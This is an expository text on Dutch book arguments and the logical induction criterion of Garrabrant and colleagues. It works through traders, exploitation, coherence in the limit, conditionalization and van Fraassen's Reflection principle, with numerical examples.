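These worlds serve the same purpose as the "personally possible" worlds of Hacking and Pettigrew, but the reasoner cannot keep a world possible by not thinking. The deductive process rules out worlds at its own pace, and bettors can exploit this even if she has ignored the proofs.

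### Prices and orders

A market is a computable sequence of price lists P_1, P_2, P_3 and so on, each of which gives every sentence a rational price from 0 to 1. On any one day, the prices may violate the other probability axioms in any way. Despite its name, a market represents a single reasoner who posts a new list every day and, as in the classical argument, must buy or sell any number of shares at her posted prices.

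The criterion depends only on the prices she lists each day, which avoids the difficult question of what she already believes. Most people know that "1+1 is even" is true, but they would have to count before judging the same claim about a long sum of ones, and it is unclear whether they already know the answer before counting.

Each day, a trader produces a trading strategy that determines how many shares it buys or sells in each of finitely many sentences. These numbers may depend on all the prices up to and including that day's, but they must vary continuously with them. Formally, each number is given by a formula built from prices and rational numbers by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two values, and dividing by a value that is at least 1.

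*Logical Induction* gives the example of a trader that compares the price of a sentence φ with the price of its double negation, not-not-φ. The trader subtracts the price of φ from the price of not-not-φ, buys that many shares of φ, and sells the same number of shares of not-not-φ. If φ is priced at 0.40 and not-not-φ at 0.55, it buys 0.15 of a share of φ and sells 0.15 of a share of not-not-φ. The two sentences have the same truth value in every plausible world, so the payouts cancel and the trader keeps 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 dollars without any information about whether φ is true.

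The continuity rule, which requires the size of a trader's order to change continuously with the price, deals with sentences about prices. Let χ be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 0.50. Without the rule, a trader could buy one share whenever the price was below 0.50 and sell one otherwise, and it would profit at every possible price. Under the rule, a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must order nothing at some price in between, and the reasoner can post that price.

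An efficiently computable trader must write out its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n, so it is allowed more computing time each day. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) remark in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that this particular limit is not crucial to the definition.

### A floor and no ceiling

A trader's worth is the same kind of sum as the reasoner's net result s · (w − c) in the classical argument, taken over all the days on which it has traded. Let T_i[φ] be the number of shares of φ that it buys on day i, with a negative number for a sale. Its worth on day n in world W is

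W(T_1 + … + T_n) = Σ_{i≤n} Σ_φ T_i[φ] · (W(φ) − P_i(φ)),

where W(φ) is 1 if φ is true in W and 0 if it is false. The trader exploits the market if the set

{ W(T_1 + … + T_n) : n = 1, 2, 3, … and W ∈ PC(D_n) }

is bounded below but not bounded above. There must be some floor below which its worth never falls, on any day, in any world that is plausible on that day. And for every sum of money, however large, there must be a day and a world plausible on that day in which the trader is worth more.

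The growing list of proofs changes what the same shares are worth. Suppose a trader buys four shares of "1+1=2" at 0.90, sells three shares of "1+1≠2" at 0.05, and sells one share of Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) at 0.98. It pays 3.60 − 0.15 − 0.98 = 2.47 dollars. Its worth in the different worlds is:

| | Goldbach's conjecture true | Goldbach's conjecture false |
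|---|---|---|
| 1+1=2 true | +0.53 | +1.53 |
| 1+1=2 false | −6.47 | −5.47 |

Once the deductive process lists "1+1=2", the worlds in the bottom row are no longer plausible, and the trader can only gain.

A trader who makes a Dutch book only once does not exploit the market, because the gain is bounded. If a reasoner prices S and not-S at $0.51 each, a trader who sells her one share of each is sure to gain 2 cents, but no more. If she keeps these prices forever and the trader repeats the sale every day, the trader's total gain by day n is 0.02 × n dollars in every plausible world. That gain grows without bound, so the trader exploits her.

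### Two worked examples

Suppose the reasoner prices "1+1=2" at 0.50 every day, and a trader buys one share from her every day. Let t be the day on which the deductive process first lists the sentence. Before day t, the sentence is false in some plausible worlds, and in those worlds the trader has lost 50 cents on every share, so its worth can fall to −0.50 × (t − 1) dollars. From day t onward, every share is worth a dollar in every plausible world, so the trader is worth 0.50 × n dollars on day n. If t is 100, the trader's lowest worth is −49.50 dollars, on day 99. It is worth 50 dollars the next day and 500 dollars on day 1,000. The trader exploits the market because its worth is bounded below but grows without limit.

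The floor can be at any finite level. In an abridged draft of *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues point out that if all of a trader's orders are scaled down until it never risks more than a dollar, its winnings will still grow without limit, only more slowly.

The same daily purchase does not exploit a reasoner who prices a sentence at 0.50 forever if the axioms can neither prove nor refute that sentence. By day n, the trader has gained 0.50 × n dollars in some plausible worlds and lost 0.50 × n dollars in others. No proof ever rules out the worlds where it loses, so its possible losses grow without bound.

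A trader can still profit from undecidable sentences if they are logically related. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither prove nor refute either sentence alone. The reasoner prices φ at 0.20 and ψ at 0.30, and the trader buys ten shares of each for 5 dollars in total.

| | Trader's worth |
|---|---|
| φ and ψ both true | +15 |
| Exactly one of them true | +5 |
| φ and ψ both false | −5 |

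When the deductive process lists "φ or ψ", the worlds in the last row stop being plausible, and the trader's net worth is at least 5 dollars in all the others. If the reasoner never changes these prices and the trader buys the same shares every day, the trader loses at most 5 dollars for each day before the proof. From then on, its net worth is at least 5 dollars for every day it has traded, so it exploits the market. In the simplest case, ψ is the negation of φ, and the trader does not have to wait for a proof.

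### Waiting for proofs

Garrabrant and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a person behind the market who pays a dollar on each share if and when the deductive process lists its sentence. This resembles Hacking's rule that a bet pays only once people have found out the truth, a rule that put additivity in doubt. The definition of exploitation avoids that problem by valuing shares before they pay. A share of S and a share of not-S are together worth exactly a dollar in every plausible world from the day of purchase, with no discount for delay, even if no proof ever comes.

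A trader can therefore exploit a market without ever receiving any cash. The trader that buys φ and ψ pays the reasoner 5 dollars every day forever, and none of its shares ever pays out. The reasoner's "loss" is the difference between her prices and what the shares are worth in the plausible worlds. This fits better with the view that a Dutch book reveals a fault in how she values things than with the view that it threatens her with losing money.

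Slow proofs also limit how fast a trader can safely bet. Suppose that on day n the reasoner prices "decimal number 2^n of π is a 7" at 0.991, and the deductive process settles the sentence on day 2^n. Each day, a trader sells her one share of that day's sentence. The trader will owe a dollar on only about a tenth of these shares, but by day 1,024 the process has settled just ten of the sentences. The other 1,014 could all be true in some plausible world, where the trader would lose 0.9 cents on each. By day 1,048,576 the process has settled only twenty, and in the worst plausible world the trader is more than $9,400 in debt. Because its possible losses grow without limit, the trader does not exploit the market, even though the reasoner's prices are far too high.

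The trader can solve this problem by selling one share and waiting until the process settles it before selling another. It then has less than a cent at risk on unsettled bets. If about a tenth of the digits it bets on are sevens, it gains 89 cents per bet on average, and it can make unlimited bets over an endless run of days. Garrabrant and colleagues use a trader of this kind to prove that a logical inductor learns the right frequencies for sequences that look random. To stay within polynomial time, their trader searches for settled bets for only a limited time each day, so it may detect a result late, but it eventually detects every one.

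### The two arguments side by side

Garrabrant and colleagues present the criterion as a weaker version of the classical ban on Dutch books. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares logic to a tree that grows from its axioms. Logical induction allows only bets based on parts of the tree that a bettor can compute quickly.

| | Classical Dutch book argument | Logical induction criterion |
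|---|---|---|
| Who bets against the reasoner | A bookmaker who chooses a finite set of bets after seeing her prices | A trader that places finitely many orders each day, which vary continuously with her prices |
| What the bettor may compute | Anything | Whatever it can compute in time polynomial in the number of the day |
| Which worlds count | All possible worlds, fixed from the start | Worlds that respect "and", "or" and "not" and everything proved by that day |
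| What counts as a loss | Any loss, however small, in every world | A trader's worth that has a floor in all plausible worlds and no ceiling |
| Over what time | One moment, for a synchronic book | An endless run of days |
| What follows if the bettor succeeds | Her prices at that moment are incoherent | Her whole sequence of prices fails the criterion |

Only the whole sequence of prices can fail the criterion, so it sets no limit on how incoherent the prices may be on a particular day or how long they may stay incoherent.

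### Why the bettor must be limited

The limit on computation accommodates reasoners with little time. It is also needed because, without it, no computable market could satisfy the criterion, at least when the deductive process lists the theorems of a theory that can prove facts about computer programs.

For each day n, Gödel's method of self-reference gives a sentence χ_n that is true exactly when its price on day n is below 0.50. The reasoner's prices are computable, so a finite calculation settles whether χ_n is true, and the deductive process will eventually list either χ_n or its negation. A trader with enough time can run the reasoner's program to find the price p of χ_n before placing its order.

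If p is below 0.50, then χ_n is true. The trader buys a share for p and gains 1 − p, which is more than 50 cents. If p is 0.50 or higher, then χ_n is false. The trader sells a share for p and never has to pay out, so it gains at least 50 cents. The continuity rule doesn't prevent this, because the trader has already worked out the price for itself and places a fixed order, to buy one share or sell one share, that doesn't vary with the posted prices.

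Until the proof arrives, some plausible worlds may give χ_n the wrong truth value. In such a world, the trader loses p dollars if it bought and 1 − p dollars if it sold, which is at most $0.50. It waits for each bet to settle before placing the next, so these possible losses don't add up. After k settled bets it is worth at least $0.50 × k, and the one open bet can reduce this by at most $0.50. Its worth therefore never falls below −$0.50 and grows without bound, so it exploits the market.

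This works against any computable market, and the trader needs only a little more time than the reasoner spends on her prices. So no logical inductor can compute all its prices in polynomial time, because an efficiently computable trader would then have time to carry out the same plan. A reasoner who satisfies the criterion must therefore do more computation than each of the bettors who test her, whereas in the classical argument the bookmaker may know far more logic than she does.

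Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's prices for the sentences χ_n approach 0.50. The prices come so close that efficient traders cannot reliably tell which side of 0.50 a price is on, and therefore whether to buy or sell.

The side that can compute the other's next move wins such a contest. Svozil (2026) shows this for ordinary asset prices in *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading*. A trader that has the program generating the prices can compute each move in advance and, if the price always moves, profit at every step. Conversely, for every trading program that always returns an exact position, one can construct a computable series of prices on which it loses whenever it holds a position. Suppose a trader holds one share in the first period, bets on a fall in the second, and then stops. If prices run 100, 90, 99, it loses 10 and then 9. In the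 existence proof for logical inductors, the price-setter also chooses prices after computing the traders' strategies, but it must deal with infinitely many traders at once.

### A computable market that passes

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every deductive process there is a computable market that satisfies the criterion. By contrast, no algorithm can meet the classical standard for arithmetic, which requires coherent prices for all sentences and a price of 1 for every theorem.

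The construction begins by combining the orders of all efficiently computable traders. No algorithm can tell in general whether a program always finishes in polynomial time, so the reasoner lists every pair of a program and a polynomial, and stops each program when its polynomial's time limit runs out. On day n, she runs the first n traders on the list with every whole-dollar budget from 1 dollar up, scaling down each trader's orders so that it cannot lose more than its budget in any plausible world. She then multiplies the orders of trader k with budget b by 2^(−k−b) and adds everything together. With these weights, the combined trader can never lose more than 2 dollars. If any single trader could exploit the market, one of its budgeted versions would have unlimited gains and the others together could lose at most a fixed amount, so the combined trader would exploit the market too.

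The reasoner must still find prices at which the combined trader gains almost nothing. Suppose a rule raises each price by the number of shares the combined trader would buy, or lowers it by the number it would sell, keeping the price between 0 and 1. The orders vary continuously with the prices, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, some list of prices stays the same under this rule. At those prices, the combined trader buys shares only at 1 dollar and sells them only at 0, so it cannot profit. The exact prices may be irrational, so the reasoner searches for a list of rational prices at which the combined order on day n gains at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world. Over all days, these gains total at most 1 dollar. The combined trader therefore fails to exploit the market, and so does every efficiently computable trader. The search is far too slow for practical use. A trader with time to repeat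 it could still win with the sentences χ_n, but no such trader is efficiently computable.

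## How much incoherence the criterion allows, and for how long

The logical induction criterion applies to a whole sequence of prices, so a reasoner can lose a million dollars to a simple Dutch book today and still satisfy it. In an abridged draft of their paper, Garrabrant and colleagues say that no efficiently constructed Dutch book should exploit the reasoner's beliefs "indefinitely".

She therefore gives up guarantees about any given day and keeps only those about the long run. Their strength depends on how easily a bettor can find the fault in her prices and how soon a proof makes it safe to bet on that fault.

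### Why an obvious fault cannot last

The trader that sold one share each of S and not-S every day at 0.51 also exploits a reasoner who always prices φ and not-φ at 0.60 each. It sells the pair for $1.20 and will owe exactly $1, so it gains 20 cents a day in every plausible world, whether φ is provable, refutable or neither. If the two prices always added up to 0.80, a trader could make the same profit by buying both shares every day.

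Nor can she escape by making the mistake more and more rarely. Suppose the prices add up to 1.20 only on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and to 1 on all other days. The trader doesn't have to predict the bad days, because its orders can depend on the prices posted that day. Let the gap on day n be

g(n) = P_n(φ) + P_n(not-φ) − 1.

The trader sells g(n) shares of each sentence, or buys |g(n)| shares if g(n) is negative. The order varies continuously with the prices, and the trader gains g(n)² dollars in every plausible world. It gains 4 cents on each bad day, or a dollar for every 25, so its gains would have no limit if the bad days never stopped.

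A gap of 0.20 or more can therefore occur on only finitely many days. The same is true of a gap of 0.01, although the trader then needs 10,000 such days to make a dollar. Since this holds for a gap of any fixed size, the gap must shrink toward zero.

### Why finitely many bad days do no harm

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets post the same prices on all but finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. They call this closure under finite perturbations. In their example, someone takes a logical inductor and sets the price of every sentence to 0 on the 23rd day. A trader can then buy shares in "φ or not-φ" for nothing that day, and each share is worth a dollar. If it buys 2^23 shares, it gains $8,388,608. The market still satisfies the criterion because this gain is a single finite sum.

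To prove the theorem, suppose that some trader exploits the original market. We need a trader that exploits the altered one. The same strategy may not work, because later orders can depend on the altered prices. For example, if a trader's daily order equals the price of φ on day 23, changing that price changes all its later orders. We therefore make a copy of the trader that stores the original prices for the altered days in its program and uses them wherever the trader's formulas refer to prices on those days.

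The copy places the same orders in the altered market as the trader does in the original. After the last altered day it also pays the same prices, so all later trades have the same results. Results on the altered days can differ by at most a fixed sum, because the copy trades finitely many shares on those days and no price changes by more than a dollar. The copy's total results therefore still have a floor and no ceiling, so it exploits the altered market. The argument also works with the two markets swapped.

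The theorem needs the copy to be able to store the old prices or calculate them quickly, a condition that Garrabrant and colleagues do not include in it. The copy can do this in the market they construct, where only finitely many sentences have a price above 0 on any day. But their definition of a market also allows infinitely many prices above 0 on one day, and then the theorem can fail.

Changing a logical inductor's prices on a single day can make it exploitable. Let χ_n be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 0.50. Suppose we change only the day-1 prices, so that every χ_n from χ_2 onward costs 1 dollar if it is true and nothing if it is false. These prices are computable, because running the original market's program settles each sentence. On each later day n, a trader can look up the day-1 price of χ_n, then buy a share if that price is 1 and sell a share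 if it is 0. The trader gains at least 50 cents per bet and can wait for each bet to settle before placing the next, so it exploits the altered market.

When every list has finitely many nonzero prices, the theorem holds, and no finite record of prices can show whether a reasoner satisfies the criterion. She satisfies it even if she posts absurd prices for a million days, provided she then switches permanently to those of a logical inductor. If she instead posts a logical inductor's prices for a million days and then prices φ and not-φ at 0.60 each forever, she fails.

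### How fast the gap must close

The criterion does not limit the size of an order. When the prices of φ and not-φ add up to more than 1, selling both carries no risk, so the trader can sell as many shares as it can specify. Suppose it sells 2^n × g(n) shares of each on day n. The number 2^n has only n + 1 binary digits, so the trader can write it down in polynomial time. In every plausible world it gains

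2^n × g(n) × g(n) = 2^n × g(n)²

dollars that day. A logical inductor must therefore keep the sum of 2^n × g(n)² over all days finite.

A gap of g(n) = 1/n on day n is larger than the criterion allows. A trader that sells g(n) shares gains 1/n² dollars on day n, or about $1.64 over all days, so it does not exploit the market. But a trader that sells 2^n × g(n) shares gains 2^20/400, or about $2,621, on day 20 alone, and its daily gains keep growing. If the gap is instead 2^(−n), the second trader gains 2^(−n) dollars on day n and never more than a dollar in total.

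Even a gap that halves every day is too large for a logical inductor, because a trader's orders can grow much faster than the gap shrinks. Garrabrant and colleagues let a trader define a number on one line of its strategy and square it on the next, so a trader that starts with 2 can reach 2^(2^n) in about n lines. If the gap on day n is g(n) = 2^(−n), a trader that sells 2^(2^n) × g(n) shares of each sentence gains 2^32/2^10 = $4,194,304 on day 5, and its gains then grow without limit.

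These results give the rate at which the gap must eventually shrink, but not when the shrinking must start. The sum of 2^n × g(n)² must be finite, but it can be arbitrarily large. If the sum is a million, g(n) is at most 1,000/2^(n/2). On day 20 this bound is 0.98, which hardly restricts a gap that can never exceed 1. By day 40 it is below 0.001.

The same rate applies to any relation that already holds in every plausible world and that a trader can write down in time, even if the trader can't verify it. Suppose a fast program writes out a new, very long tautology every day. Checking one with a truth table might take longer than the age of the universe, but all of them are true in every plausible world. A trader can therefore buy 2^n × (1 − price) shares of day n's tautology at no risk, so the price of each day's tautology must approach 1 just as quickly.

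### When the proof comes later

Much less follows if a relation holds but the deductive process has not yet proved it. Suppose a slow program outputs either 0 or 1 for every input. Let φ_n be the sentence that it outputs 0 for input n, and ψ_n the sentence that it outputs 1. The deductive process takes until day 2^n to prove that exactly one of these sentences is true. On day n, the reasoner prices both at 0.60, and a trader sells her one share of each.

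| | Trader's result |
|---|---|
| Exactly one of φ_n and ψ_n true | +0.20 |
| Both true | −0.80 |
| Both false | +1.20 |

The worlds in the last two rows remain plausible until day 2^n. If the trader sold 2^n shares of each sentence every day, its possible losses would grow without limit, so it would not exploit the market even though every bet would eventually pay.

The trader can limit its risk by betting on one pair at a time. Its first bet, on day 1, settles on day 2. It then bets on the day-2 pair, which settles on day 4, the day-4 pair, which settles on day 16, and the day-16 pair, which settles on day 65,536. By then it has made 80 cents. Its next bet settles on day 2^65,536, a number with 19,729 digits. If the reasoner makes the same mistake forever, this trader exploits her, because its worth never falls below −0.80 and grows without limit. But it wins so slowly that we can no longer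 conclude that she corrects the mistake quickly.

Garrabrant and colleagues use a more flexible trader for the general case. It tracks which of its investments are already sure to be profitable, and scales down new ones so that the total at risk on the others stays bounded. For any efficiently computable sequence of pairs like φ_n and ψ_n, they prove that the sum of the two prices on day n approaches 1. They say that the market learns such a relation "in a timely manner", meaning that for every margin of error there is a day after which the sum for each new day's pair stays within that margin of 1, but they place no limit on how late that day may be.

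### Coherence in the limit

A logical inductor's price for any one sentence approaches a limit, since otherwise a trader could keep buying it low and selling it high. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these limiting prices are coherent. They rely on a theorem by the logician Haim Gaifman from 1964, which says that prices are probability-weighted averages of the worlds consistent with the axioms if they meet three conditions:

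- Every theorem has a price of 1.
- Every refutable sentence has a price of 0.
- If the axioms prove that φ and ψ are not both true, the price of "φ or ψ" is the price of φ plus the price of ψ.

If a theorem's price approaches 0.90 instead of 1, then after some day s the theorem is true in every plausible world and its price stays below 0.95. A trader that buys one share every day after day s gains at least 5 cents per share, so it exploits the market. If the price of a refutable sentence approached 0.10 instead of 0, a trader could exploit the market by selling shares.

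The horse race prices from the classical argument can illustrate the third condition. Suppose that φ and ψ cannot both be true, and that the prices of φ, ψ and "φ or ψ" approach 0.30, 0.20 and 0.60. After some day s, the deductive process has ruled out the worlds in which both are true, and each price stays within 0.01 of its limit. Each day from then on, the trader sells one share of "φ or ψ" for at least 59 cents and buys one share each of φ and ψ for at most 52 cents in total. It gains at least 7 cents a day, and the payouts on its shares cancel out in every plausible world. In their shorter 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues describe the proof as a translation of the standard Dutch book arguments into the language of traders.

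Unlike the classical bookmaker, each of these traders has to start on the right day, s, which is written into its program. Perhaps nobody knows the right value of s, but one exists, and a trader that starts on that day needs very little computing time. The criterion rules out exploitation by every efficiently computable trader, including those that nobody could identify. The proof therefore shows that the prices become coherent in the limit, but it gives no way to find out when they are close to coherent.

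The reasoner can never post all the limiting prices, because no algorithm can compute coherent prices for all sentences of arithmetic. In 2012, Abram Demski published a different computable procedure that is also coherent in the limit. Coherence in the limit is a weak requirement on its own. Until the slow program finishes on a given input, a reasoner could be certain that it outputs 0 and equally certain that it outputs 1. The logical induction criterion allows this for any one input, but not for every new input forever.

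### Why no algorithm can give a date

The criterion alone sets no date by which prices must be nearly coherent. For any date, there is a logical inductor that prices every sentence at 0 through that date.

Choosing a particular logical inductor doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an algorithm could take any sentence and margin of error and return a day after which the price stays within that margin of its limit. The reasoner could then run her own program up to that day and find the limiting price to within that margin. The limiting prices would therefore be computable, which is impossible for the sentences of arithmetic.

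Garrabrant and colleagues prove the stronger result that no algorithm can give correct dates, even if they only have to be correct for theorems. Such an algorithm would have to return a day for every sentence φ and margin ε such that, if φ is a theorem, its price is above 1 − ε on every later day. It could return any day for a sentence that is not a theorem.

One could then determine whether φ is a theorem by running two searches at once. The first looks for a proof of φ. The second tries the margins 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and looks for a day after the predicted date on which the price is no higher than 1 minus the margin. If φ is a theorem, only the first search can succeed. If it is not, the criterion implies that its price approaches a limit below 1, so the second search eventually succeeds. Exactly one search therefore ends, and one can tell from which it is whether φ is provable. But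 no algorithm can decide this for every sentence, at least in a consistent theory that can represent computations, so the algorithm for dates cannot exist.

In the market that Garrabrant and colleagues construct, the only part of the delay that nobody can compute in advance is the wait for a proof. Once a relation is safe to bet on, a date follows from the weights they give the traders. Trader k, with a budget of 1 dollar, has a weight of 2^(−k−1) in the combined trader, starting on day k. The combined trader can never gain more than 1 dollar, and its other members can never lose more than 2 dollars in total. Trader k can therefore gain at most 3 × 2^(k+1), or 6 × 2^k, dollars. If trader k is the one that sells 2^n × g(n) shares of φ and of not-φ, then on every day n from day k onward,

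2^n × g(n)² ≤ 6 × 2^k.

On day k + 16, this gives g(n)² ≤ 6/65,536, so the gap is less than 0.01. It stays below 0.01 on every later day.

Once the deductive process has listed a theorem, a similar calculation gives a date by which the theorem's price must be close to 1. This doesn't contradict the impossibility proof, because no algorithm can tell for every sentence whether the process will ever list it.

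Even a computable date may be too late to be useful. If the list of traders is ordered by the length of their descriptions in binary digits, a trader with a 100-digit description may come after about 10^30 others. Putting this trader first would keep the gap below 0.01 from day 17, but it would move other traders down the list, and their bets might matter more. Every order that includes all the efficiently computable traders satisfies the criterion.

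### Running time

Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between the time a logical inductor spends on each day's prices and the number of days those prices take to settle, but they leave its size an open problem. They do not give a running time for their algorithm, because the running time depends on the order in which the reasoner lists the traders and candidate prices.

The daily search for prices is slow. For each candidate list, the reasoner has to work out the result of the combined order for every assignment of true or false to the sentences in it, and each additional unrelated sentence doubles the number of assignments. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal".

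Limiting traders to less computing time, such as a fixed multiple of n² steps on day n, would allow faster markets, but a trader that needed more time could exploit them forever. Garrabrant and colleagues also suggest choosing a narrow subject, using only very fast traders, and finding approximately stable prices with a standard method such as gradient descent, which improves an answer in small steps. In 2016, they left open whether such a program would learn logical patterns well in practice.

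### Books that remain open on a given day

A logical inductor can still be open to several kinds of Dutch book on any given day, if a sure loss means a loss in every world consistent with the axioms:

- Anyone who can add two prices can profit when φ and not-φ are priced at 0.60 each. There is no limit on how much they can win in a day, but for any one sentence such a large gap can occur on only finitely many days.
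- Anyone who chooses a sentence after seeing the day's prices can make a Dutch book against the market that Garrabrant and colleagues construct. Each day's list prices all but finitely many sentences at 0, so there is always a longer tautology to buy for nothing. An efficiently computable trader cannot rely on this forever, because once the reasoner includes it in her calculation, she sees its order before she sets the prices.
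- A trader that is still far down the list may know a simple way to profit from the same market. On day n, the reasoner has considered only the first n traders, so this trader can keep winning at least until its turn comes.
- Someone who has computed a remote digit of π can buy the correct one of ten shares for about 10 cents. The price of that share eventually rises to a dollar, but the bettor can move on to a new digit every day if they have enough computing time.
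- A bettor who can calculate the reasoner's prices in advance can win about 50 cents a day from the sentences χ_n, forever.
- Someone who knows that exactly one of φ_n and ψ_n is true, and who has no limit on debt, can bet on every pair without waiting for proofs. Unless the two prices add up to exactly 1, each pair offers a sure gain, and the bettor can raise the stakes as the gap shrinks.

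## Bets spread over time: updating, reflection and trading across days

Dutch books against a single day's prices do not determine how a reasoner's prices should change from one day to the next. The logical induction criterion applies to a whole sequence of daily prices, so its closest classical counterpart is the diachronic Dutch book, in which a bookmaker bets with the reasoner both before and after she learns something.

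### Conditional prices and new prices

On the standard theory, she should learn by conditionalization. Her conditional price for S given T is

price(S given T) = price(S and T) / price(T),

and if she learns T and nothing else, this should become her new price for S. Suppose she prices S at 0.20, T at 0.20 and "S and T" at 0.10. Her conditional price for S given T is 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.50, so learning T should raise her price for S from 0.20 to 0.50.

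The synchronic argument does fix her conditional price today. A conditional bet on S given T costs 50 cents, pays a dollar if both sentences are true, and refunds the 50 cents if T is false. She can build the same bet from one share of "S and T", which costs 10 cents, and half a share of not-T, which costs 40 cents. If she set any other price for the conditional bet, a bookmaker could trade it against those shares for a sure gain.

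None of this determines what she should charge for S tomorrow. Hacking made this point in his 1967 paper, which called the step from conditional prices to new prices the "dynamic assumption". Suppose she learns T and then prices S at 0.60. Her prices are coherent on both days. A bookmaker who had foreseen the 0.60 could have bought the conditional bet from her for 50 cents and later sold her a share of S for 60 cents. If her new price had been 0.40, he would have needed the opposite trades. But Hacking's reasoner announces her new prices only after the evidence arrives, and withdraws the old ones at the same time. The bookmaker must choose his side before he knows which way the price will move, so he cannot guarantee a profit.

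### A book against a planned departure

David Lewis found a book that works if the bookmaker knows her plan, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. A supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works it out with the prices above. The reasoner is about to learn whether T is true, and nothing more. She already intends to price S at 0.60 if T is true. The bookmaker makes these trades:

- He sells her a ticket that pays 10 cents if T is true. At her price for T, it costs 2 cents.
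- He buys the conditional bet on S given T from her for 50 cents.
- If T turns out to be true, he sells her a share of S for 60 cents.

| | T false | T true, S true | T true, S false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket on T | −0.02 | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| Conditional bet she sold | 0 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| Share of S she bought | none | +0.40 | −0.60 |
| Net result | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

If T is true, she has sold S for 50 cents and bought it back for 60, so she loses 10 cents on those trades whether or not S is true. With the ticket on T, she loses the same amount whether or not T is true. That sure loss is her price for T times the difference between her planned price and her conditional price, or 0.20 × 10 cents = 2 cents. If she had planned a price below 50 cents, the bookmaker would have reversed the two trades on S and still sold her the ticket on T. Brian Skyrms proved the converse in 1987,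 showing that conditionalizing protects a reasoner from books of this kind.

The book does not refute Hacking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Bas van Fraassen's point that the book works only if she commits herself to the new price before anyone knows whether T is true. If she will probably, but not certainly, carry out her plan, the bookmaker can add a side bet that he wins if she does something else, but she must then have a definite price for the sentence that she will make this change. The encyclopedia concludes that the argument rules out at most a plan to depart from conditionalization. It does not apply to someone who has no plan and simply finds herself at 0.60 after learning T.

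If she does have such a plan, her fault is that she treats one bet in two ways: she now prices S given T at 0.50, but intends to price S at 0.60 if T turns out to be true. This resembles the fault of pricing S and not-S at 0.51 each, which also loses 2 cents. The two faults are less alike than the equal losses suggest, because she is not willing to trade at 0.60 today and only expects to be willing later.

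The book also depends on what else she might have learned. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow showed in 2019 that people who conditionalize can face a sure loss when the things they might learn overlap. In a familiar game show, for example, a prize is behind one of three doors, and the reasoner, who has picked door 1, prices each door at 1/3. The host, who knows where the prize is, then opens one of the other doors to show that it is empty. If he opens door 3 and she conditionalizes on "the prize is not behind door 3", her price for door 1 rises to 1/2. The same happens if he opens door 2. A bookmaker can therefore buy a share in door 1 from her for 33 cents before the host acts and sell it back for 50 cents afterward, so she loses 17 cents whichever door he opens.

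"The prize is not behind door 2" and "the prize is not behind door 3" are both true if the prize is behind door 1. The bettor should have conditionalized on "the host opened door 3", which rules out "the host opened door 2". If the host chooses at random when doors 2 and 3 are both empty, her price for door 1 then stays at 1/3 and the Dutch book fails. Lewis's argument supports conditionalization only when the propositions a bettor might learn exclude one another and together cover every case.

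Evidence can also be too vague to make her certain of anything. Suppose a crackling radio report raises her price for T from 0.20 to 0.60. Richard Jeffrey's rule keeps her conditional prices for S fixed and weights them by her new prices for T and not-T. Her price for S is 0.50 given T and 0.10 / 0.80 = 0.125 given not-T, so her new price for S is 0.50 × 0.60 + 0.125 × 0.40 = 0.35. Armendt found a book against anyone who plans to follow a conflicting rule. Armendt's book has the same limitation as Lewis's, and Jeffrey did not regard fixed conditional prices as a strict requirement.

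### Trusting one's later prices

In 1984, van Fraassen used a similar Dutch book to defend a much more controversial principle he called Reflection. Under Reflection, if a reasoner supposes that her price for A at some later time will be r, then on that supposition her price for A now should also be r. It follows that her current price should be the average of her possible later prices, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she thinks tomorrow's price is equally likely to be 0.80 or 0.40, today's should be 0.60.

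Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, gives an example of someone who breaks this rule. Early one evening, Delia prices "kebabs are healthy" at 0.70. She thinks there is a 20 percent chance that she will be drunk by 10 p.m. and will then price it at 0.90 for no good reason. Supposing that this will happen doesn't change her present opinion, so her price conditional on it is also 0.70.

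A bookmaker sells her a ticket for 4 pence that pays 20 pence if her price at 10 p.m. is 0.90. He also pays her 70 pence for a bet on healthy kebabs that is void unless her price reaches 0.90. If it does, he sells her a share at that price.

| | 10 p.m. price is not 0.90 | Price is 0.90, kebabs healthy | Price is 0.90, kebabs unhealthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket on her later price | −£0.04 | +£0.16 | +£0.16 |
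| Conditional bet she sold | 0 | −£0.30 | +£0.70 |
| Share she bought at 10 p.m. | none | +£0.10 | −£0.90 |
| Net result | −£0.04 | −£0.04 | −£0.04 |

These are Lewis's trades again, with "Delia's price at 10 p.m. will be 0.90" in place of T. Delia has no plan to change her mind, but the trades only require her to put a price on the possibility.

Yet Delia's prices seem sensible, and other violations of reflection are even harder to fault. William Talbott imagined a woman who clearly remembers eating spaghetti last night and prices the claim that she did at 0.99. She eats spaghetti about one night in ten, and in a year she will have forgotten the dinner, so her price will then be about 0.10. Reflection requires her price now to be 0.10, conditional on its being 0.10 in a year. In an example of Christensen's, someone has just swallowed a drug that will convince him within the hour that he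 can fly. The drug won't affect his memory or his other opinions, but he would be foolish to treat his future confidence as evidence that he can fly.

### What the book for Reflection shows

One response is to restrict what the bookmaker may know. Mahtani points out that he cannot be given the bettor's future prices in advance. Suppose someone's price for "the cricket will be canceled" rises from 0.50 in the morning to 0.75 at lunchtime because storm clouds have gathered. A bookmaker who had foreseen the change could take 25 pence from her, though she has done nothing wrong. He should therefore learn each price only when she adopts it. This restriction does not protect Delia, because her bookmaker can wait until 10 p.m. and check her price then.

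Christopher Hitchcock suggested that a book shows irrationality only if the bookmaker needs no information that the bettor lacks. The same condition separates a Dutch book from an ordinary bad bet. The book against the woman who forgets her dinner may therefore not show that she is irrational, since the bookmaker may have to remember something she does not. The man who has taken the drug has no such excuse, because he forgets nothing.

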